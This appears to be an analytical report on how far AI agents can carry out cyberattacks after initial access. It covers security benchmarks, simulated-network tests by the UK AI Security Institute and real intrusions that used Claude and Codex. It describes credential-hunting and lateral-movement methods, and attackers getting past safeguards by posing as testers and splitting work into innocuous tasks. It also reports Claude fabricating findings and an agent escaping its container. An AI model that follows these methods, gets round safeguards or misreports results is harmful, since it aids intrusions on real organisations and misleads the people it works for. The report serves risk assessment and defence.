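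Security tests show the same clustering. *MobileCybench* (2026) gave agents two attempts to find flaws in each application set-up. An agent triggered a flaw at least once in 77 set-ups, and both times in 47 of them. Counting each successful attempt separately, the other attempt at the same set-up also succeeded about three-quarters of the time, although even the best agent succeeded in only 38% of its set-ups.

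A task can easily look impossible when the agent attempting it is only unreliable. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, points out that an agent that solves a task one time in ten will fail eight times in a row 43% of the time.

An agent can also fail every time at a task that another agent can do. *CWE-bench* (2026) tested how well agents repair security flaws, with four attempts at each of 250 tasks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on 138 tasks, never on 68, and sometimes on only 44, so more attempts would have added little. But Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 of the 68 tasks that GPT-6 Astra always failed, so at least those 33 were possible.

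The remedy depends on which of these causes is behind the failure. An unreliable agent needs more attempts, while an agent with a blind spot needs a different method or a better model. If a precondition is missing, even a much better model will fail unless it finds another route, as CISA's red team did when it used phishing to get into the federal agency's Windows network.

### AgentCyberRange

AgentCyberRange, the Fudan University test from June 2026, helps to separate these causes because Liu and colleagues ran it with and without hints.

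The web half uses 15 real applications, such as WordPress, with 110 flaws between them. Of these, 56 were publicly known, 18 were previously undisclosed, and the researchers planted the other 36. SQL injection accounts for 19 of the flaws, arbitrary file reading for 5, and template injection for 1. In each application, an agent had 150 steps to find and exploit as many flaws as it could.

In the network half, only 43 of the 156 machines across the 8 simulated networks are on the intended attack routes, and the rest are decoys or ordinary supporting services. An agent had 500 steps per network and scored by leaving a marker file on each machine it took over.

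Both halves had three levels of hints. At the lowest level, the agent got no hints, only a web address or the network's entry points. At the middle level, Liu and colleagues gave it the addresses of the vulnerable pages or a map of the network. At the highest level, they added the type of each web flaw or details of the network's weaknesses, such as known software flaws and the locations of leaked credentials.

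The table shows the average success rate over three attempts, in per cent.

| System | Web: no hints | Web: locations | Web: locations and types | Network: no hints | Network: map | Network: map and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 16.1 | 32.1 | 33.0 | 31.7 | 32.5 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 14.5 | 20.6 | 23.9 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 30.1 |
| GLM-5.1 with Claude Code | 8.2 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 10.6 | 14.7 |
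| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 8.2 | 14.5 | 20.6 | 12.2 | 10.6 | 16.2 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max with Qwen Code | 12.4 | 21.5 | 20.0 | 13.0 | 13.0 | 17.9 |
| Kimi-2.6 with Kimi Code | 3.0 | 12.1 | 10.0 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Small score differences in the network half mean little. The single-attempt scores are all whole numbers out of 41, so they apparently cover roughly the machines on the attack routes, and one extra machine adds more than two percentage points. Liu and colleagues also excluded 12 attempts in which Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue for safety reasons.

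Unreliability explains some of the failures. Over three attempts without hints, GPT-5.5 found 31 of the 110 web flaws, but it found 14 of those in only one attempt. In one network, it attacked the same vulnerable messaging service in two attempts. It first used a ready-made exploit, which failed, but the second time it wrote its own and took over the machine.

Given three attempts at each target, GPT-5.5 succeeded at least once on 28% of the web flaws and 44% of the network targets. If every attempt had an equal, independent chance of success, its average rates would have produced about 41% and 68%. Missing preconditions can't explain much of this gap, because the researchers had built a route to each target. More likely, some targets were easy for GPT-5.5 while others were almost out of its reach.

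### What the hints changed

In the web half, GPT-5.5's success rate doubled when it had the addresses of the vulnerable pages, but hardly changed when it also knew the types of flaw. With the addresses, it found 52 flaws over three attempts, including at least 21 that it had missed without hints.

Agents often stayed on an application's most obvious pages. Liu and colleagues counted the interactions needed to get from the home page to each flaw. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions away but only 11% of those six away. In one case, the researchers created a path traversal flaw by removing a check on file names from a function deep in WordPress's administration area. An agent had to get into that area and find the function before testing it. Deeper flaws may also have been harder in other ways, so depth may not fully explain the drop.

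Hints and repeated attempts also narrowed the gap between AI models. When given both the locations and types of the web flaws, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 each found 43.6% of them in at least one of three attempts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average was much lower, so GPT-5.5's advantage with those hints was mostly greater reliability.

Local knowledge alone doesn't explain the effects of the hints. The location of a flaw in a standard copy of WordPress isn't local knowledge, because an attacker could learn it by studying the same version. A network map is local knowledge, but it barely helped GPT-5.5, and four of the other five systems did slightly worse with it. An agent with a map still has to work out which machines matter and how to get into them, and it could often discover much of the layout for itself.

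Hints detailing the weaknesses helped every system in the network half. These hints combined product facts, such as the identifiers of known flaws, with local facts, such as where someone had left a password, so the experiment can't show which kind made the difference. A test that gave some agents only the flaw identifiers and others only the locations of credentials would be more informative.

Even with every hint, GPT-5.5 missed more than half of the network targets on average. But its best-of-three score rose to 68%, from 44% without hints, so many of the remaining failures were probably mistakes in carrying out attacks it could complete.

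### The wiki that agents didn't search

One failed chain shows what finding a local fact can involve. An agent had to break into the server running Confluence, the fictional company's wiki, recover credentials from it, log in to the wiki and find a password for GitLab, where the company kept its source code. The agent then had to read the code of a file-management program and exploit a flaw it found there.

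Agents took over the wiki server but didn't search the wiki systematically, so they missed everything that followed. None of the six systems completed the chain without hints. Liu and colleagues also tried PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, and it failed in much the same way.

The GitLab password was specific to the system under attack, but an agent didn't need to know the system to look for it. Staff often write passwords in shared documents, so an experienced intruder would search a company wiki for them, much as CISA's red team searched the federal agency's file servers. The agents had access to the wiki but didn't look for the password there, which suggests that they tend to overlook this kind of search.

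GPT-5.5 could find and use local facts over several steps, but not dependably. In another network, it took over a reporting server, searched a database on it and found an administrator's password for a website in the next part of the network. It used the website to take over another machine, and from there reached a third network, but it failed to obtain the credentials it needed for the final machine.

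Agents also spent many steps on machines that had no exploitable weakness, while a skilled human tester would have concentrated on more promising ones.

### Why the two scores aren't comparable

Agents in the network half started with the addresses of a few entry points but no foothold. They had to break into one of them, usually through a web application or another exposed service. The network score includes some web exploitation, so GPT-5.5's higher score there doesn't mean that it found post-exploitation easier than breaking in.

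The scoring also differed between the two halves. In the web half, an agent got credit only for flaws on the researchers' list, and had to attack the right page. GPT-5.5 found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular program for generating images and other media with AI, but this didn't count towards its score. In the network half, an agent could take over a machine by any legitimate route. The network targets also depended on each other, so a failure early in a chain could put several machines out of reach.

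Agents had more than three times as many steps for each network as for each web application, and the hints gave different kinds of help in the two halves. It is much safer to compare the same system's results at different hint levels within one half.

Neither half of AgentCyberRange includes phishing, Windows domains or cloud account permissions, which were central to CISA's exercises. Attacks on real organisations may therefore require local knowledge that AgentCyberRange doesn't test.

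### Named targets and broad searches

Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* compared agents that had a specific target with agents that had to choose their own. Wiz is a cloud security company, and Irregular is a laboratory that tests AI models' hacking abilities. They built ten websites with flaws based on real incidents and hid a string of text in each for an agent to retrieve.

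When given a named site to attack, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all solved the same nine challenges. Six cost less than a dollar per success and the other three between one and ten dollars, including failed attempts.

The agents were very good at identifying products. On a site modelled on a bank's, one agent recognised the web framework from the format of an error message, went straight to a page that the framework sometimes exposes by mistake, and solved the challenge in six steps. Another challenge required combining several parts of an application, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it in 23 steps with help from the site's public documentation. In both cases, the agent could get most of what it needed from the target and from knowledge of the product.

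Wiz Research and Irregular also gave agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and asked them to search all of it for flaws. The agents often found several of the nine hidden strings, but not all of them, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much in this broader search. They moved between sites without following up promising leads, while the human tester narrowed the search as interesting signs appeared. A success still cost no more than about ten dollars, so an attacker could easily afford the extra searching.

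Agents solved three of the nine challenges in only 30% to 60% of attempts. In one, a folder of uploaded files was open to anyone who guessed its name. Agents wrote their own lists of likely names, and failed if they left out the right one. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give at least one success about 83% of the time.

No agent solved the tenth challenge, although the human tester had shown that it was possible. The site's credentials had leaked into the history of public GitHub projects, but the agents only attacked the site directly. More attempts of the same kind would probably have failed too.

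A real investigation had a similar result. Wiz had noticed someone using a customer's cloud credentials from an unfamiliar computer and wanted to know how the thief had got them. The affected machine's public address showed only a blank error page. An AI agent spent an hour and about 500 actions trying complicated attacks on three folders that an earlier scan had found, without success. A human investigator then searched for more folders and, in about five minutes, found the control page of a messaging program that still had its default password. Messages in the program contained the cloud credentials.

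The comparison somewhat favored the human, who had watched the agent fail and used a list of 350,000 possible names, while the agent's starting folders came from a list of about 60,000. Still, the agent could have widened its search and didn't. The default password was a detail of that particular program, but finding it required deciding to look beyond the folders in the agent's instructions.

Newer models have since overtaken all the models in these results. The Wiz and Irregular study used models from 2025, and AgentCyberRange's best system used a version of GPT-5.5 from April 2026. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that GPT-5.2-Codex completed none of the ten long attack scenarios in a separate test. On the same test, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026),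 from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar jump on a harder simulated network. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of Irregular's ten scenarios at least once, so most of its remaining failures there were probably due to unreliability.

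## Where do AI agents stall, and how far has that point moved?

In 2026, newer AI models began to finish attack chains that had stopped all the earlier ones. Agents in earlier tests stalled partway through a chain, and researchers disagreed about whether they were forgetting what they had found or choosing badly what to do next. The belief that AI agents can break into a system but can't get much further comes largely from those tests, which used models far weaker than today's.

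### Chatbots that lost their place

The usual source for the claim is *PentestGPT* (2023), a paper on penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Before building their own tool, the researchers tested three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Bard) on 13 practice machines. The chatbots couldn't run commands, so a professional tester ran whatever they suggested, even when it was plainly wrong, and entered the results into the chat.

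The researchers divided the known solutions into 182 subtasks, such as listing the services a machine offers or exploiting one flaw. GPT-4 did best, completing 95 subtasks, but it took over only 5 of the 13 machines: 4 of the 7 easy ones, 1 of the 4 medium ones and neither of the 2 hard ones.

Chatbots failed most often because they lost track of earlier results, which was the cause in 74 of 195 failed trials. Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word (unrelated to the session tokens that keep a user logged in). A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. GPT-3.5's was 8,000 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words. A few long scan reports could fill it, and the oldest findings then dropped out.

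The chatbots also chose their next steps poorly. They tended to stay on the service they had looked at most recently until they ran out of things to try, and seldom went back to the others. They suggested guessing the password for almost every service that asked for one, although this rarely worked.

The researchers built PentestGPT to fix these problems. One model session planned the attack and kept a tree of finished and remaining tasks, while two others wrote the commands and condensed long outputs. The failure counts come from ordinary chatbots without this help.

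### PACEbench: one server, then no further

Two years later, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025; not the group behind AgentCyberRange) tested seven models in *PACEbench* as agents that ran their own commands. The test had 17 known flaws on single machines, plus five chains in which an agent could reach some machines only through one it had already taken over. Agents had five attempts at each chain, with up to 150 steps per attempt.

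The best model overall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, exploited 41% of the single flaws and scored 27% on the chains. In one chain, agents took over the outermost server but stalled there, failing to move to other machines, gain higher privileges or find the internal targets. The paper gives GPT-5-mini a slightly higher chain score than Claude, but that figure is inconsistent with GPT-5-mini's own total and is probably a mistake.

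The models had another weakness besides chaining. Several could exploit a particular flaw on a machine they knew to be vulnerable, but none managed it when the same machine was placed among others.

The harness caused some of the stalling. Liu and colleagues built one with separate phases for exploring, analysing and attacking, and a memory that summarised earlier work. With it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20 percentage points higher on the chains than the roughly 7% it scored with an existing harness. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, often overfilled their context windows and stopped. Three of the four commercial models were smaller, cheaper versions, so PACEbench probably understated what the best models of late 2025 could do.

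### Lost memory or poor planning

If agents stall because they forget, developers can fix the problem fairly easily with a larger context window or a store of notes, but extra memory won't help much if agents choose badly among things they still know.

*VulnBot* (2025) favoured the memory explanation. It tested two open-weight Llama models with context windows of 128,000 tokens, sixteen times the size of GPT-3.5's, and still found that lost context was the main cause of failure. *APT-Agent* (2026) argues that human testers carry passwords and other discoveries from one stage to the next, while language models often lose them and need a person to step in. It also cites evidence that models pay most attention to recent text. A model may therefore overlook a password that is still in its context window, which a larger window wouldn't fix.

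*What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026) has the most detailed classification of failures. Deng, Liu and colleagues ran five existing harnesses, including the original PentestGPT, and examined 200 failed attempts.

| What went wrong | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing tool or wrong command syntax | 26% |
| Misread output or missing knowledge | 16% |
| Forgot earlier findings | 18% |
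| Committed to one route too early | 16% |
| Kept exploring and never attacked | 12% |
| Finished separate stages but failed to connect them | 12% |

Deng and colleagues call the first two rows capability gaps, because better tools and instructions can fix them. They call the other four complexity barriers, because they occur even when an agent has the tools and knowledge it needs. Complexity barriers made up a larger share of failures on longer attacks. Capability gaps caused 68% of failures on web tasks that took one to three steps. On GOAD, a practice Windows network of five machines where a successful attack takes five to ten steps, complexity barriers caused 79%.

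Forgetting accounts for less than a third of the complexity barriers. Committing too early and never attacking are both planning mistakes, and together they caused 28% of all failures. Failing to connect the stages could be due to either forgetting or poor planning.

Deng and colleagues trace all four barriers to an agent's inability to judge how hard a route is while following it, including whether success is 3 steps away or 30. They added a mechanism that estimates this difficulty and drops routes that look too hard. Complexity barriers fell from 58% to 27%, while capability gaps stayed the same. The resulting harness, PentestGPT v2, took over four of GOAD's five machines, compared with at most two for the older harnesses. The same harness failed to search the company wiki in AgentCyberRange, so the mechanism didn't solve the problem everywhere.

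They also concluded that better models alone would not remove these barriers. Their results on GOAD partly supported this. With GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, four of the five older harnesses took over no machines and the fifth took over one. With the much stronger GPT-5, each harness took over one more machine than it had with GPT-4o. The conclusion was reasonable in February 2026, but later results make it look much weaker.

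### Notes that didn't help

Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (*Big Enough to Break Out*, 2026) tested the memory explanation by giving agents somewhere to keep notes. They ran an older version of PentestGPT, which needs a person to type in its commands, with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, on ordinary university computers. They ran a newer version, which works by itself, with Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger commercial model.

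Both versions attacked three practice machines. They took over Metasploitable 2, which has several separate flaws and needs no particular chain, every time. The other two, Bob and Tr0ll, each require a chain, which the researchers divided into 14 subtasks. Kimi K2.5 completed 7 subtasks in its one attempt at Bob, and 9 and 7 in its two attempts at Tr0ll. Claude Opus 4.8 completed all 14 in all three of its attempts at each machine. Its attempts at Bob cost about $6 on average, ranging from less than $2 to more than $10.

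The researchers then let each version record what it had already examined and consult the record before choosing its next task. Neither did any better, and the older version took nearly three times as long to reason at each step. This is limited evidence about whether memory helps, because Claude was already succeeding every time and never repeated work it had lost track of. The researchers tested notes with Kimi only on Metasploitable 2, which it could already solve, and not on Bob or Tr0ll, where it had stalled and might have benefited.

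The transcripts of Kimi's three stalled attempts show where the agent got stuck. On Bob, it could run code, but then spent about six rounds on variations of one method for raising its privileges and never found the credentials that would have given it root. In its first attempt at Tr0ll, it tried the decoy text inside a file as the password, when the password was the file's name. It then spent about ten rounds guessing logins.

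In the second attempt at Tr0ll, the agent did forget its earlier work, and analysed a recording of network traffic again as though for the first time. It recovered and later found an address that pointed to a hidden web page, but it mistook the address for a location in a program's memory and spent the rest of the attempt following that up. In all three attempts, the agent found something that could have taken it further but didn't use it.

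Lovelace and colleagues also made three attempts at a longer target, Enigma, using the newer harness with Claude Opus 5 and no notes. All three reached the 60-decision limit without gaining a foothold. Each consisted almost entirely of exploring and testing the same two services, and the final records of two attempts contain no attempted exploit.

The researchers attribute this to planning, because the agent never set itself exactly the same task twice. That is plausible, but the harness gives its planner only a handful of recent tasks and findings. Without a fuller record of how thoroughly it has covered a service, the planner might well keep dividing that service into smaller pieces. The researchers suggest running Enigma again with notes as the next experiment, which would help settle the question. In any case, an attempt that never gains a foothold provides no evidence of what an agent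 can do after gaining one.

These samples are very small, with one to five trials for each combination of machine and set-up. An agent that succeeds half the time would still have a one in eight chance of succeeding in all of three trials. The two versions also differed in model, harness, memory and the role of the human, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. All three practice machines have published solutions, which the models may have seen in training.

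Even so, an open-weight model in an outdated harness got about halfway through two attack chains, and no company could have refused the requests sent to it.

### The Last Ones: a chain of 32 steps

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, where the attacker has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the route has 32 steps in nine milestones. It involves finding machines, exploiting flaws, stealing credentials, moving laterally and working out how a program behaves without its source code. AISI planted the route, so a missing precondition can't explain a model's failure.

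The agents used a standard harness with ordinary security tools. When a model's context window filled, the harness condensed the older material, so an attempt could run to 100 million tokens.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. None completed the whole range. The best single attempt completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert about 6 hours and the whole range 14. The last ten steps therefore accounted for more than half of the human work, so the step count makes the attempt look closer to success than it was. AISI later raised its estimate for the whole range to 20 hours.

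The first full solutions came in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model finished in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model finished in 6 of 10.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps out of 32 | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
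| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | Not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | Up to 100 million | Not stated | 6 of 10 |

Earlier agents stalled partly because they were not allowed to run for long enough. Claude Opus 4.6 got about six steps further with ten times as many tokens, and AISI saw no sign of the gains levelling off. The gains were roughly logarithmic, so each further step took more tokens than the one before. An attacker needs only money, not special skill, to run an agent for longer. PACEbench's limit of 150 steps and Enigma's limit of 60 decisions may have ended some attempts that would have succeeded with more time.

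Better models mattered at least as much. With the same 10 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed nearly six times as many steps as GPT-4o. This suggests that a new kind of harness isn't the only way to get agents through long chains. It doesn't settle the argument about memory, because newer models may be better at both planning and using what is in their context windows.

Claude Mythos Preview was still unreliable in April, succeeding in only three of its ten attempts. If each success counts as 32 steps, the other seven attempts stopped after about 18 steps on average. If every step has the same, independent chance of success, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts requires about 96% reliability at each of the 32 steps, and succeeding in 6 of 10 requires about 98%. The difference between the two versions could also be due to chance, since each had only ten attempts.

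A second range, Cooling Tower, gives better evidence that the newer version had improved. The range simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical equipment. The most recent models in AISI's first comparison had averaged fewer than two steps. The April version of Claude Mythos Preview also failed to finish, and AISI notes that it got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

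Both ranges were easy in some important ways, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Both also started after the attacker had gained initial access, so they tested post-exploitation more than breaking in.

### Zero Energy: no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which it expected to last for some time. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit a route into a well-designed network where nobody has deliberately left one.

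The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network has three separate Active Directory systems, for corporate staff, management and research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including a dedicated workstation for administrators' sensitive work, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on the machines that watches for attacks.

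Each model controlled a machine connected to the network but had no network account. AISI told it to obtain the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of the domain's Windows machines. AISI gave it no further guidance.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed attempts | 42.6 hours | $429 |
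| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news reports compared that time with the five months AISI took to build the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that building a test and passing it are different tasks.

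Twelve successes out of twelve is much stronger evidence of reliability than the 3 or 6 out of 10 on The Last Ones. An agent with an 80% success rate would have only about a 7% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. But two models from the same company are a narrow sample, and AISI has not yet tested other developers' models on this range.

The way the two Astra models succeeded also goes against what Deng and colleagues predicted in February, that new kinds of attack requiring creative reasoning were beyond language models. According to Zorz, the models in Zero Energy formed hypotheses about the services they were attacking, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals, and combined what they learned on different machines. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

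GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show that a model can be good at the individual steps of an attack and still fail to complete a long one. Irregular found that it succeeded in 94% of short network-attack tasks, compared with 100% for GPT-6 Astra. That small difference was a poor guide to their results on Zero Energy, which GPT-6 Astra solved every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved. The other models' success proves that Zero Energy could be solved, and AISI thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

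### What made Zero Energy easier than a real network

AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with hacking. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits on cybersecurity work than the version OpenAI keeps for security professionals it has approved. The results therefore show what the model can do without safeguards, which matters if someone bypasses them or another developer releases an equally capable model that lacks them.

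The network's monitoring software could block some actions automatically, but no person or AI system investigated its alerts or isolated a machine. At the water utility in CISA's exercise, defenders isolated the first three computers within 20 minutes. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, which would have given such a team plenty of time to notice it.

Newer models also haven't clearly improved at staying hidden. In Irregular's evasion tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This doesn't necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Irregular and AISI may define "hardened" differently.

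AISI turned off some of Zero Energy's Windows protections because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which makes stored logins harder to steal. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

The network was also unusual in being small and having no cloud services or real users. An attacker had fewer machines to search, but also fewer chances to find the forgotten accounts and password files that helped CISA's red teams so much. It is unclear whether a typical company's network would be harder or easier for these models. AISI still regards the results as a lower limit on what the models can do, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human adviser might improve the results. The National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their risks.

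### Starting on the inside

A mistake in the set-up affects what can be concluded from the result about chaining. AISI meant the models to start outside and break into one of the company's external machines before they could reach the internal network. But a router misconfiguration let them disguise their connections as coming from inside, so they could contact protected internal services and the domain controllers without first taking over an external machine.

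The models had still not been given any credentials by this error.

They had to obtain those themselves and use them to gain control of the research domain. AISI compares their starting position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold, so the result is much stronger evidence about post-exploitation than about breaking in.

That makes the result stronger evidence against the claim that agents stall at chaining, meaning that they gain a foothold and then fail to build on it, as they did in PACEbench. In Zero Energy, the models started with roughly what a foothold provides and completed the rest in every attempt that ran to the end. A long chain no longer seems to be a barrier in itself for the strongest models on a small network where nobody responds to alerts. Weaker models still stall, and the strongest might too if defenders kept locking accounts and isolating machines.

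It is much less certain how reliably the same models would have broken in from outside. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all of Irregular's short tasks on finding and exploiting software flaws, which suggests that the models might have managed it. But Zero Energy's external machines were part of its defences, and the models could go around them. Thesis9 reports that the next version of the range will test the two situations separately, starting some attempts outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

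## What have AI agents done after entry in real intrusions?

In real intrusions since 2025, AI agents have searched the first compromised machine for credentials, used them to reach other systems, and copied databases, often with only brief instructions from a person. Much less is known about what these agents did and how often they failed than about agents tested on simulated networks like AISI's.

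### Six intrusions compared

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a state-backed group used the company's Claude models. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026), written for the security firm Sysdig, reconstructs an intrusion through Marimo, a programming tool. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* covers a novice who broke into at least 14 companies.

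Another security firm, Gambit Security, investigated thefts from online shops, and PCWPlus' *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével* summarises the investigation. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a breach announced by Spain's data protection agency, the AEPD. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) details the most recent case, which was reported by the security firm SOCRadar and concerns payment companies.

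| Intrusion | How the attacker got in | What the AI did next | What a person decided | Where it failed | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, September 2025 | Flaws that Claude found in the targets' systems | Collected credentials, moved between systems, searched databases | The targets, when to attack, use of credentials, what to take | Only a handful of about 30 targets confirmed as breached; some invented results | Anthropic |
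| Marimo, May 2026 | A known flaw in Marimo | Used stolen keys to reach another machine and copy a database | Unclear | No failure reported | Clark, for Sysdig |
| At least 14 companies, reported June 2026 | Flaws in services exposed to the internet | Checked its access and collected data | The aims, in vague prompts | An apparently unsuccessful attempt to steal cryptocurrency | OALABS |
| Online shops, July to September 2026 | Website flaws that one agent found and another exploited | Planted card-stealing code, took card records | The direction of the attacks, in short commands | No confirmed break-in at roughly 70 of about 100 targets | Gambit Security |
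| Breach reported in Spain, September 2026 | A login, after a scan of files | Found flaws inside the application, changed personal data, opened invoices | Not known | Not known | AEPD |
| Payment companies, November 2026 | Familiar web flaws | Probably extracted the card data | The targets and a single prompt | No card data at one processor the attacker entered | SOCRadar |

### The espionage campaign

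Anthropic detected this campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, such as checking one password, and gave them to separate agents.

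Once inside a network, the agents listed its internal services and picked out valuable ones such as databases. They took credentials from configuration files, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. In one example, an agent logged in to a database with stolen credentials, copied account details and password hashes, and created a new account so the attackers could return. It then sorted the stolen data by how useful it would be to an intelligence service.

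The agent spent 2 to 6 hours on the database work, while a human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. In an earlier phase, the agent spent 1 to 4 hours finding a flaw and preparing an attack, with 2 to 10 minutes of human involvement. People also approved the use of stolen credentials to move to other systems.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers may still have needed the human part to get most of their results, because Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. A few minutes of human checking may therefore save many hours of an agent's work. Anthropic considers these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

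The campaign also offers evidence on whether agents stall because they lose track of earlier findings. The attackers' software recorded each attack outside the model, in files that listed the services, credentials and data found so far. Agents could therefore resume an attack after several days, and the attackers apparently handed some of their access to other teams. The chatbots in the PentestGPT study had kept losing this kind of information. The files seem to have helped, but Claude was also a much stronger model than those chatbots, so the files may explain only part of the improvement.

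Anthropic could see only the attackers' use of Claude, not what they did with other tools, so its estimate of how much of the work humans did is based on part of the operation. It also named no victims and published no technical traces that outsiders could check.

### The Marimo intrusion

Marimo lets people write and run code in a web browser. A flaw in it, CVE-2026-39987, gave outsiders a command line on any unpatched server they could reach. On 10 May 2026 an attacker used the flaw to enter a server and started looking for credentials 30 seconds later.

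The server held two sets of cloud credentials. The attacker used them to take a private login key from a store of secrets in Amazon's cloud. That key gave access to a jump server, where a file contained the password for an internal database. The attacker then copied the database's structure and contents.

Clark describes no software flaw after the first. Every later step used a credential obtained in an earlier step, much as in CISA's exercises. The credentials were specific to the victim's systems, but most were in standard places, such as configuration files and the file from which PostgreSQL's tools read saved passwords. An agent with general knowledge of such systems would know where to look.

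The attack took about 69 minutes according to the article's timeline, although Clark says in the same article that it took less than an hour. The attacker spent about 15 minutes on the Marimo server, did nothing visible for 48 minutes, and finished in another 6. The work on the jump server, including copying the database, took less than two minutes.

Because of the long pause, the attacker took 67 minutes to reach a second machine, more than twice CrowdStrike's average for human criminals. Clark suggests the attacker was moving the stolen credentials from one set of tools to another. A person may have done that, in which case the agent didn't run the whole chain by itself.

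Clark's evidence that an agent was involved comes from the recorded commands, not from the attacker's prompts. One set of commands began with a note in Chinese that means "see what else we can do". The commands also divided up and shortened their output, which helps a program reading it but is of little use to a person at a keyboard. Clark accepts that a well-written script could have any one of these features, but bases the conclusion on all of them appearing together in such a short time.

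Another of Clark's arguments is less convincing. The attacker requested a table of credentials by name, although nothing on the jump server showed what the database was for. Clark treats this as a guess from general knowledge. But the attacker had asked for a list of the tables eight seconds earlier and may have read the name there. That would still suggest the attacker was reading the output and reacting to it, as an agent does.

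Clark doesn't say whose systems these were. Security firms often run decoy servers to record attackers, and if this was one, someone planted the credentials for an intruder to find. The case would still show what an agent can do with such credentials, but not how often ordinary companies leave them exposed.

Sysdig reported a second intrusion through the same flaw on 29 May. Clark's *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* describes an agent that escaped the container meant to separate Marimo from the rest of the machine. The agent then reached credentials for Kubernetes, software that manages applications across many machines.

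### A novice and 14 companies

OALABS researchers learned the novice's methods from a server he had broken into and was using to attack others. The server's owner, a friend of the researchers, copied the novice's working folder before cleaning the machine. The researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

According to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026), the attacker often gave Claude vague prompts and left it to work out the details. Claude researched the services that a company had exposed, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them and checked whether it had gained access. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation and Data Theft* reports that Codex did less of the work, mostly research, reviewing reports and examining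 machines. The prompts made the work look like authorised testing, which got past most of the agents' safeguards.

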